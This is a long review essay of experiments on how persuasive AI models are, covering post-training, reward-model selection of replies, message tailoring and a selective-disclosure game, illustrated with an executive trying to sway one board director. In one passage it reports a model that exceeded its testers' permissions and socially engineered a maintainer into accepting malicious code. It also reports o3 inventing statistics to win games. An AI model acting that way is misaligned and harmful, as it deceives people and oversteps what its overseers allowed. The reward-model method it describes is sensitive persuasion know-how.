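Post-training could easily outweigh size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to be equally large, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers' own trend line predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The later GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which had probably taken several times as much computing power to train. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the study, accordingly describes the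 gains from size as modest next to those from post-training. (Information about the individual participant, as noted earlier, added less than either.)

A point or two can still matter in a close vote. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the director has a 40 percent chance of voting yes and that unrelated events shift her support with a standard deviation of 5 points. An extra 1.6 points would raise her chance to about 53 percent, and an extra 3.5 points would raise it to about 67 percent. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the same gains would raise her chance to about 44 and 49 percent. These estimates assume that she responds as members of the public do, so they are probably too high.

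### Training a model to persuade

The *Levers* researchers also post-trained models specifically for persuasion. Their most successful method used a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, together with a measure of how far that person's opinion had moved.
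2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. This copy is the reward model.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 different replies every time its turn came, or 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored all the replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the process began again with the longer conversation.

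The persuading model does not change. The procedure is the same as choosing the best of ten drafts at every turn, except that the judge has learned from tens of thousands of measured outcomes, and the executive has no such outcomes.

Choosing replies in this way added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computing power to train. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no measurable effect. The reward model added only 0.6 points to the finished commercial models' average of 9.8, perhaps because their replies are too similar for the choice to matter much.

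This both weakens and supports the argument about insiders. An outsider with a free model and a good reward model can match a slightly older commercial system, so a developer can easily lose the advantage of having a larger model. But an insider can use the same methods on a stronger model and can also change its post-training directly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what made the later GPT-4o more persuasive, or whether anyone intended it.

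The data is probably the hardest ingredient to obtain. AISI withholds most transcripts from the experiments against human experts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion could help someone train a persuasive model. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could collect such records more easily than a lobbying firm could. But those records would show how the public responds, and neither the company nor the lobbying firm has thousands of conversations with company directors in which the effect on opinion was measured.

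The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training also made more mistakes. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22 checkable claims each, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. If an executive sent the director a memo like that, it would contain six or seven errors that the director, a former auditor, might notice. However, the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not a source of the persuasive effect. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate and it persuaded no better. A careful persuader could therefore check the memo and remove the errors, perhaps with little loss of persuasive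 effect.

### Differences between current models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments on more recent systems, with 19,145 people. The issues were a higher federal minimum wage in the United States and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, from November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The four models ranked in the same order on tuition.

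The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. When simply asked to persuade, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 percentage points across both issues. When the researchers told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect fell to 11.0. The same instruction raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3, so with the better instruction for each, the two models were about equally persuasive. All of these models were publicly available. A customer who tries several with different instructions could well do better than an insider who relies on one company's weaker private model.

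GPT-5's result also complicates the idea that facts are what persuade people. Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations and found that cited sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change, while suggestions that the participant take some action had a strong one. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the participant is already changing their mind. The AISI experiment that slowed the models down is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to the slow version, but it doesn't show that every model should list as many facts as it can to persuade people.

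In the same experiments, the chatbots were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On immigration, the first experiment's models moved 20.3 percent of people on average, compared with 13.5 percent for a video advertisement. The comparison gave the chatbots an advantage, because the advertisement lasted a minute at most and the median conversation ran to seven turns.

Research of this kind lags behind the technology. Data collection for the AISI experiments ended in May 2026, and the newest systems tested were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was consistently the most persuasive. There seem to be no published experiments on people using unreleased models or models released in the second half of the year. In October, Linch wrote that it was surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current systems were.

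He also suspects that ordinary experiments understate what a model can do. OpenAI's contractors compared GPT-4o's arguments with those on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts with the same model on that forum, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile. The two tests measured success differently, and in the secret one the model posed as a trauma counsellor and as a victim of rape. Part of the gap may come from lying, which a real persuader could also do.

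### Opinions and actions

All the comparisons between models so far are based on opinions, and the rankings may not hold for actions. The first of the two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* combined five models with three types of conversation. Across the 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasive strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but with only 15 and eight data points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate one.

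Where participants reported learning more, their opinions moved further (a correlation of 0.87), but they weren't any more likely to sign (−0.15). Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Since every strategy worked fairly well, the choice of strategy may matter less for actions than for opinions, and an insider might gain less from a more refined persuader than the opinion scores suggest.

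Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. The director is undecided, so the executive needs to change her opinion first, and the evidence on facts and volume seems the right guide for that. The methods that produced signatures might be more useful with his three existing supporters, if he wants one of them to speak up at the meeting.

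### Who gains from persuasive AI

Outside experiments, there is little sign of AI persuading people on a large scale. AISI reported this in December 2025, and Tadepalli (2026) reached a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* after the 2026 US midterm elections. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7 percent replied. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Linch gives such real-world evidence more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between a typical person's and a typical professional's.

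These doubts are more reassuring about elections than about boardrooms. Voters can ignore a text message, but a director has to read her board papers, and an executive can telephone her. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to persuade them to accept malicious code. This was trickery more than argument, but the model needed to influence only one person with the authority to approve a change, rather than the public.

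*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes two ways such systems could concentrate influence. Power could go to the users with the best access, most likely the companies, campaigns and governments that already spend heavily on persuasion, and they could replace the professionals they now employ with AI. Based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, private access to a larger or better-trained model may add a few points to the roughly 13 that public models achieve. That could tip a close vote, but it matters less than whether someone can get a memo to the director at all. A much stronger unreleased model could change this estimate, and outsiders would have no experimental evidence of whether it had.

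Developers could also gain power, even if every user has the same access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose the executive and the three directors who oppose him all use the same assistant, and its developer has trained it to write a strong case for takeovers and a weak one against them. The developer would have tilted the vote without knowing anything about the undecided director or having a better model than anyone else. This method suits someone who wants many decisions to lean the same way. It is clumsy for an insider who cares about one vote, because the change has to be in place beforehand, it affects every other customer who asks about takeovers, and an opponent can avoid it by using a competitor's model.

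The researchers also give a reason to expect the opposite. If skilled persuasion becomes cheap, small charities and local activists could compete with organisations that have always been able to pay for it. But reaching people would still cost money. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. With a single decision-maker, the obstacle is usually access, which AI doesn't provide. Cheap persuasion would help weak groups most where officials must consider what the public sends them, as in a formal consultation on a new regulation. There, a group with no lawyers could submit a brief as thorough as an industry association's.

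## Experiments on tailoring messages to members of the public

The chief executive can get a strong generic memo for almost nothing, so the dossier is useful only if a memo tailored to the director would persuade her more. Several teams have measured that difference with members of the public by having the same model argue for the same position with and without information about the reader. In the largest experiments, the information added less than half a point on average. Some smaller ones suggest bigger gains, and in a few the tailored message did worse.

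### Small gains and null results

The researchers behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tried three ways of using personal information:

1. They gave the model the participant's opinion on the issue, as a score from 0 to 100, together with the participant's own written explanation of it.
2. They trained open models on successful conversations from earlier in the project. About half of the training conversations came with the participant's score, the explanation and nine more facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to them.
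3. They gave the same eleven items to the reward model that chose among the persuader's candidate replies.

The pooled gain from tailoring was 0.43 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method gained more than 1 point. The effect is probably real, but it is about a twentieth of what an average conversation achieved. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, which takes no knowledge of the reader, added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two instructions that sound more attentive to the reader, appealing to the audience's core moral values and drawing out the participant's views before arguing, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

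The reward model provides the strongest evidence of the three methods, because it was trained on conversations that paired these personal details with a measured change of opinion. If people differed a lot in which replies persuaded them, and the eleven items predicted those differences, the reward model should have found them, unless the candidate replies were too similar. But the models in the comparison group could also adjust to what people told them over a seven-turn conversation. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of having the personal details from the start, which shrinks with every reply. They measured it only in conversations, so it may be different for the executive's memo.

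In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested something closer to the memo. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against Americans' existing views on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' politics in the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants read one generic message. Others read one message that GPT-4 wrote after being given their age, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home town, party and ideology. The researchers instructed it not to mention any of these details. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with the model, and the control groups got messages or chats about board games.

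The tailored message did not detectably outperform the generic one on either issue, although the researchers had expected it to. The treatments generally moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points. This result is compatible with the *Levers* experiments, because the design could reliably detect only differences above roughly 1.5 points and would have missed a gain the size of the one found there.

Argyle and colleagues also checked how far the messages differed in substance. They had a model state each message's core argument in one sentence, and the sentences from the tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. They intended this, because they wanted to vary the tailoring while holding the argument constant. But it means the experiment mostly tested different wording for the same argument, which seriously limits how well it applies to the executive, who is reading eleven years of committee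 minutes in the hope of finding a different argument.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) put people's self-reported demographic and political data into GPT-4's instructions. According to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the model was broadly persuasive, but the data made no significant difference.

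Even a gain of 0.43 points could matter if the vote is close enough. Suppose again that the director has a 40 percent chance of voting yes and that unrelated events shift her support with a standard deviation of 5 points. If she responded like the average participant, the gain would raise her chance of voting yes to about 43 percent, or to about 41 percent if the standard deviation were 15 points.

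### GPT-4 with and without personal data

The best-known evidence in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which reports 600 short debates with 900 people. Participants debated either a human or GPT-4, on topics about which people held weak, medium or strong opinions. In half the debates, the opponent saw six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. This gave 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3), with 50 debates in each. Participants argued a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

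The most quoted result is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. This figure compares debates against GPT-4 with debates against a human who had no personal data, and it excludes pairs in which the two were equally persuasive. The odds of ending up in closer agreement with the opponent were 81.2 percent higher against GPT-4 with data, a ratio of 1.812, and 1.812 divided by 2.812 is 64.4 percent. The last column is calculated the same way for the other comparisons.

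| Comparison | Change in odds of closer agreement | 95% interval | Share of unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data, against a human without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4 without data, against a human without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| Human with data, against a human without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 60% |

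The first row changes both the persuader and the information. Only the last row isolates the information, and its interval includes zero. The article originally reported this contrast as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attributed that result to a calculation error and corrected the P value to 0.07. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage for personalization, and they suspect that the groups were too small.

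The correction shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. A P value of 0.04 from 150 debates per group was already weak evidence, and the corrected value of 0.07 is only slightly weaker. The best estimate is still a sizeable gain, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight drop in the odds to more than a doubling.

Other details make the result harder to apply to the director. On topics where people held strong opinions, even the comparison with human opponents was no longer statistically significant. Participants were also defending positions they might not hold. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, they tended to finish closer to the side they had argued, perhaps because arguing for it had persuaded them. The researchers also analysed the texts and found no sign that the data had changed how GPT-4 wrote. Tone, length and the share of analytical language were much the same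 with and without it. Any gain from the data must have come from something those measures miss, such as the choice of argument.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reviews two other cases in which the lack of a comparison with unpersonalized messages misled people. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which chatbots adapted to participants' stated political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. When they added a group that received no personalization in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference. Costello and colleagues found that their chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but they personalized every persuasive conversation, so their results cannot show how much the personalization contributed.

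### Messages that readers rate highly

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported an early and much-cited positive result. ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, the matched messages had significantly more influence than unmatched ones. Psychological traits may be more useful than age for tailoring messages, because a person who doesn't care about being 45 has no reason to prefer an argument for 45-year-olds.

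Later researchers cite this work mainly as evidence about *perceived persuasiveness*, meaning how convincing people say a message is. This differs from a persuasive effect because a reader can rate a message highly without changing her mind.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues compared ratings with behaviour. They ran advertisements for a news article on Meta's platforms in Britain, aimed separately at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Each group's advertisement came in a generic version and three tailored ones. One changed the tone, another added themes the model associated with the group, and the third picked out the parts of the article most likely to appeal to that group. None of the tailored versions significantly increased likes, comments, shares or saves, and for some groups a tailored version reduced them.

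Survey answers were a poor guide to which advertisements people would engage with. Most groups said they preferred the generic advertisement, which did no better than the others when it ran. When older adults judged what would appeal to their peers, they favoured the one version that significantly reduced engagement among older adults. However, the groups in the field test were not truly random, because Meta's algorithm determined which users saw each advertisement, and liking an advertisement does not show that it changed someone's opinion. Still, an executive who asks a few former directors which draft they find most convincing would be relying on the kind of judgment that failed here.

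### The cost of tailoring to the wrong person

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested how people respond to messages tailored to the wrong profile. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Each post was either generic, tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

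In the first experiment, correct tailoring did not significantly increase donations over the generic posts, and wrong tailoring reduced them. In the second, the correctly tailored posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average, the generic posts 11.1 percent and the wrongly tailored ones 11.0 percent. The gain from correct tailoring was significant in this experiment, but it amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post.

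In the second experiment, participants did find GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts less persuasive, rating them 4.55 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts and 4.93 for its correctly tailored ones. Ratings of posts by human writers showed no such drop. Perhaps the model followed the profile more closely than the human writers did, which would make its mistakes more obvious.

The executive can use figures like these to work out how accurate his reading of the director has to be. If correct tailoring gains *g*, wrong tailoring loses *l*, and *p* is the chance that he has read her correctly, tailoring pays when

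*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

Based on the donations in the second experiment, *g* is 2.6 and *l* is 0.1, so he should tailor if he has even a 4 percent chance of being right. In the ratings of the AI-written posts, correct tailoring gained nothing, so by that measure he shouldn't tailor however good his information is. The donations in the first experiment also suggest that he shouldn't tailor. The evidence is too inconsistent to give him a threshold, but it shows that incorrect tailoring can be less effective than not tailoring.

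The posts in the third group were also wrong about nearly everything. A dossier is more likely to be wrong about one thing, for example by presenting a nine-year-old newspaper column as the director's current view. The director might not notice a single error, but she knows who is writing to her, and she may resent a false assumption about her beliefs more than a stranger would resent a misdirected charity appeal.

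### Tailoring that the reader can see

Even accurate tailoring can do harm if it is conspicuous. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain to judge a flood-barrier project in an invented city, so that nobody had an opinion beforehand. Participants first read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but it told half of the participants that it would explain things in terms of their background, and drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers also varied its tone between neutral and warm, with praise and emojis in the warm version.

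The plain assistant, which was neither warm nor tailored, was the most persuasive. Tailoring made the neutral assistant less persuasive, as participants' confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. Warmth without tailoring reduced persuasion by about the same amount. When warmth and tailoring were combined, their effects roughly cancelled out, and the assistant was no more persuasive than the plain one.

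The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words were not about the flood barrier. They may have diluted the argument or made people notice that someone was trying to win them over. When the researchers controlled for length and readability, the effect of tailoring was no longer significant, but tailoring had itself changed both, so the adjustment can't show which explanation is right. People's decisions varied less between assistants. With each assistant, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

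This experiment tested one rather clumsy way of using personal information, which is to display it to the recipient. An executive does something similar when he writes to a director, "as a former auditor, you will appreciate". If he instead uses his dossier on the director only to decide that the memo should open with the debt ratio, the director sees a shorter memo and no sign of the research. Argyle and colleagues' instruction not to mention personal details was closer to this second approach, and in their experiment tailoring neither helped nor hurt.

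### Using a person's own words and bodily reactions

Most of these persuaders had only survey answers to work with. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that could use people's Reddit posts. The study looked at *counterspeech*, replies that challenge or calm down someone who has posted a toxic comment. A version of Llama 2 wrote replies to comments in political communities on Reddit. Depending on the version, the model could see the previous messages in the conversation, the user's last ten posts, or a summary of the user's style and interests based on twenty posts. The study compared 36 combinations of such inputs and training methods.

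Some light combinations of conversation and user history made replies seem more suitable and more persuasive than generic ones, while several of the other methods made them worse. More processing of information about a person therefore doesn't reliably help more. Someone writing a single reply would also have to pick the right combination without seeing the results for all 36. Crowdworkers judged the replies, and their judgments don't show how the person who wrote the toxic comment would have reacted. Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that did measure reactions. In that experiment, replies written to fit the particular hateful post could increase toxicity, whereas generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

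A persuader can also adapt to how someone is reacting in the moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people wore virtual reality headsets and argued with GPT-4 Turbo about topics on which they had a clear position. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The researchers told participants about this only after the first two of their four conversations.

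While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the adaptive chatbot on a seven-point scale. That would be 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, more than twenty times the gain in the *Levers* experiments. With so few participants, however, the interval is wide, from about 1 point to 18. One participant explained the gap between ratings and opinions, saying that the chatbot's points were quite valid but changed nothing because the participant's view was already very strong.

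It is doubtful that the bodily signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive. The ordinary chatbot received neither the measurements nor the instruction to adapt. The model that received both asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, and it may have persuaded people just by sounding more confident. A third condition, in which the model received the same instruction with another person's heartbeat, would have separated the effect of the signals from that of the instruction. If the signals do matter, they would matter most in live conversation, where the executive can already watch the director's face.

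### Why ordinary profiles add so little

Research from before chatbots offers an explanation. Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested political messages on a sample, then used machine learning to work out which message suited which kind of person. According to Argyle and colleagues, the method could find messages that worked better on some demographic groups, but they class the results among the more muted and conditional findings on microtargeting. The method also requires testing the messages beforehand on many people like the target, and no one has such a sample for a group as specific as undecided former auditors.

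Coppock's work suggests why such a method may find little. With Hill and Vavreck, he analysed 59 experiments on political advertising (2020) and found small effects that varied little with the message, the sender or the audience. He has also found more broadly that the same information tends to move people of different parties and backgrounds in the same direction and by similar amounts. Argyle and colleagues found a similar pattern. Some groups were easier to persuade than others. Liberals, for example, were easier to persuade on schools than on immigration. But within each group, the generic, tailored and conversational approaches worked about equally well, which in terms of the tailoring model means that people differed in persuadability but hardly at all in fit.

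Similar averages across groups can still hide large differences between individuals. Suppose there are two arguments for the purchase, each of which moves half of all people by 8 points and has no effect on the rest, and every person responds to exactly one of them. If the split is unrelated to age, party or education, each argument will have an average effect of 4 points in every demographic group. An experimenter with survey data will conclude that tailoring is useless, even though someone who knew which argument works on each person could raise the average effect to 8 points.

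No experiment here rules out large hidden differences in which arguments move people. But the *Levers* participants had explained their opinions in their own words, and those explanations should have contained some clue to which arguments would move them. If such differences were common, reading the explanations would probably have increased persuasion by more than a fraction of a point. To help much more, a dossier would have to contain something that people don't reveal when asked directly for their reasons.

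### What the persuaders knew

The experiments gave their persuaders very different information, and the amount of it doesn't predict how much tailoring achieved.

| Study | What the persuader knew about the person | Result of tailoring, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| *Levers* | Opinion on the issue and the reasons for it; in some versions, nine more facts | 0.43 points more opinion change |
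| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, party, ideology and other survey answers | No detectable difference |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political data | No significant difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | 48.7 percent higher odds of closer agreement, not statistically significant |
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | More influence |
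| El Fraihi and colleagues | Age group or gender | No gain in engagement, and some losses |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics and religiosity | No significant gain in donations in one experiment, a small gain in the other |
| Yazan and colleagues | Field of work or study, and hobbies | About 7 points less persuasion with a neutral tone; no detectable change in decisions |
| Cima and colleagues | Up to twenty of the person's past posts | Higher ratings for some versions, lower for others |
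| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size during the conversation | 0.57 points more opinion change on a seven-point scale, mixed with the effect of the instructions |

Apart from GPT-5.4, the language models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may be better at working out from a profile which argument will suit someone. If so, the older results would understate how much the same information helps now. But if people differ little in which arguments persuade them, the older results would still be a fair guide.

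Tailoring could be more effective in the executive's case than it was in the experiments. The director's eleven years of votes and minutes record how she acted when something was at stake. None of the persuaders in the experiments had this kind of information. The closest equivalent was Reddit posts, which show only how someone talks. No persuader had dealt with the person before or could return over several weeks with answers to the person's objections. Each team also applied one automatic procedure to all its participants, whereas the executive can work for a month on persuading a single reader and discard every draft that seems wrong for her.

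Other features missing from the experiments would probably work against a persuader. The participants were members of the public who had no advisers or opposing colleagues and little reason to wonder about the persuader's motives. The only official decision any of them made was about a flood barrier in a fictional city, and those who gave money to charity could give at most ten cents.

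## Experiments that reveal or hide what the target knows and wants

Most of the persuaders in the tailoring experiments knew facts about a person, such as age or party, that were only loosely related to the opinion at stake. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared games with and without more relevant information, namely what the target already knew about the options and which of the options' effects the target wanted. This is the closest any known controlled experiment has come to testing the value of a dossier on the target.

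*Theory of mind* is the ability to explain and predict what others do by working out what they believe and want. In the classic test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. The child only has to predict what Sally will do, but a persuader also has to work out which new belief would change the other person's choice and then get them to adopt it. Moore and colleagues call this *planning* theory of mind, and they built a game called MindGames to measure it.

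### How the game works

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or does not affect each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The target gives a proposal one point for each known effect it likes, subtracts one for each it dislikes, and counts unknown effects as zero. The persuader has eight short messages to persuade the target to favor one particular proposal.

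In the paper's example, the policy concerns large language models, and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader wants proposal A, while the target initially prefers C. The table marks the four facts the target lacks. The other five facts are illustrative, but any set that fits the example gives the same gaps between the scores.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
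|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and control | no effect | no effect | decreases (unknown) |
| Development speed | increases (unknown) | increases (unknown) | no effect |
| Public trust | no effect | increases (unknown) | increases |
| Target's score at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score after the two right facts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score after all four facts | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The persuader wins by disclosing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Praising A alone would leave it tied with C, and telling the target everything would show that B is the best choice. This is *selective disclosure*, persuasion by choosing which true facts to reveal. The target ends up one point better off than with C and one point worse off than with B.

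In the *revealed* version of the game, the persuader sees the target's values and the five facts the target knows. In the *hidden* version, the persuader has to ask or guess.

### A rational program as the target

In the first experiment, the target was a program that followed the scoring rule exactly. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In the later experiments, the targets were people. The persuaders were either humans or o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025 that reasons at length before it answers.

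| Share of games won | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, hidden | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| 2. People playing assigned roles | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| 3. People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, seeing the target's mind took o3 from 6 percent to 65 percent, with about 200 games in each version. The lower figure is no better than chance. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two ruin the attempt and five do no harm, so a persuader who discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

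(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that the remaining draws include both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5 percent, when *n* is six.

In the hidden games, o3 disclosed too many facts and asked too few questions about the target's mind. It averaged 5.3 disclosures and 4.7 questions per game, while humans averaged 2.5 and 6.1. Extra disclosures are risky because a persuader can't take back a fact that makes B look best. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had found the same weakness in o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. A hint that it could ask questions did not help. But one example of a well-played game raised its success in the hidden version to 60 percent, and a menu that made it choose between asking and disclosing raised it to 80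 percent. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the results suggest that a careful user could fix much of the problem.

More surprisingly, showing people what the target knew and wanted did not help them. The game requires players to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, which was hard for many people and for weaker models. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o and two Llama models each won at most 20 percent of games when the target's knowledge and wants were revealed, while o1-preview won 78 percent.

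When there is only one target, this may matter more than o3's failure to ask questions. Lobbyists have always kept notes on the people they approach. In this game, such notes helped most humans only a little, but greatly helped a model that could work out their consequences. An insider who alone had the first such model would have had a real advantage, though anyone can now use reasoning models.

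### People as targets

The second experiment used 152 people, some as persuaders and some as targets. The targets played a role with assigned values and could earn a dollar by choosing the proposal that best suited those values. This time o3 won 51 percent of the 43 games in which the target's knowledge and values were hidden, although it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game. It hardly needed to ask, because people can reveal this information in what they say. For example, someone who wonders aloud how plan A would affect technical progress shows that they care about progress and don't know the plan's effect on it. When o3 was shown the target's knowledge and values, it won 66 percent of 35 games, but with so few games the difference could be due to chance.

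The third experiment had 79 participants, and the targets kept their own preferences. They first answered survey questions about, for example, whether they wanted the development of language models to speed up or slow down. In the revealed games, the persuader saw a few of these answers, so it had less information about the target than in the other experiments. o3 still won 94 percent of the revealed games, compared with 43 percent of the hidden ones.

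Most of these victories did not come from finding the two right facts. Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational program would have chosen after hearing the same disclosures. With those choices, o3 would have won 2 percent of the hidden games and 17 percent of the revealed ones in the role-playing games. In the third experiment, it would have won 12 percent overall but actually won 66 percent.

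Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. When two proposals tied, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person might switch to please the other player without losing anything. In the third experiment, persuaders could also change how much people cared about each effect.

But o3 also made things up. The game specified only whether an effect was an increase, a decrease or no change. In the printed conversations, o3 told one target that a turbine project would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 percent and pay towns a 2 percent royalty. It told another that a longer school menu would waste 15 to 20 percent of the food. It could do this in both hidden and revealed games, so invention alone doesn't explain the gap between them. However, a model can use the information that a target cares most about the ocean to choose what to invent.

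We also learn little about whether information on the target helps from o3's lead over human persuaders, because AI beat people without any such information in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The relevant comparison is between o3 when it is told what the target knows and wants and o3 when it isn't.

### How much the 94 percent can support

The 94 percent is 17 wins in 18 games. If the games were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 74 to 99 percent, which is still above the 43 percent (10 of 23) in the hidden version. Some people played several games, so the real uncertainty is greater.

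The exclusions are a bigger problem. Moore and colleagues dropped every game in which the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, differed from the one their survey answers implied. For o3, that removed 65 of 83 revealed games and 60 of 83 hidden ones. The survey had therefore described the target well in the 18 remaining revealed games. An executive with a dossier doesn't know in advance whether it describes the director well. In this experiment, the survey answers failed to predict the first choice about three times in four.

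When the researchers put the excluded games back, the benefit to o3 of seeing the target's answers was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.13). Under this looser rule, o3's odds of winning were about 1.8 times higher in revealed games than in hidden ones, compared with about 22 times higher under the strict rule. But the looser rule can let in targets who needed no persuading because they preferred the persuader's proposal from the start, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. The real effect may well lie between the two estimates, but 18 games are too few to show where.

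When the target's answers were revealed, o3 still beat human persuaders under both rules, and its 65 percent result against the program involved none of these exclusions. The experiments therefore clearly show that accurate knowledge of what a simple, rational target knows and wants can help a model persuade it. They also give reason to expect some benefit with real people, but no reliable estimate of its size.

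### Why demographic data did so much less

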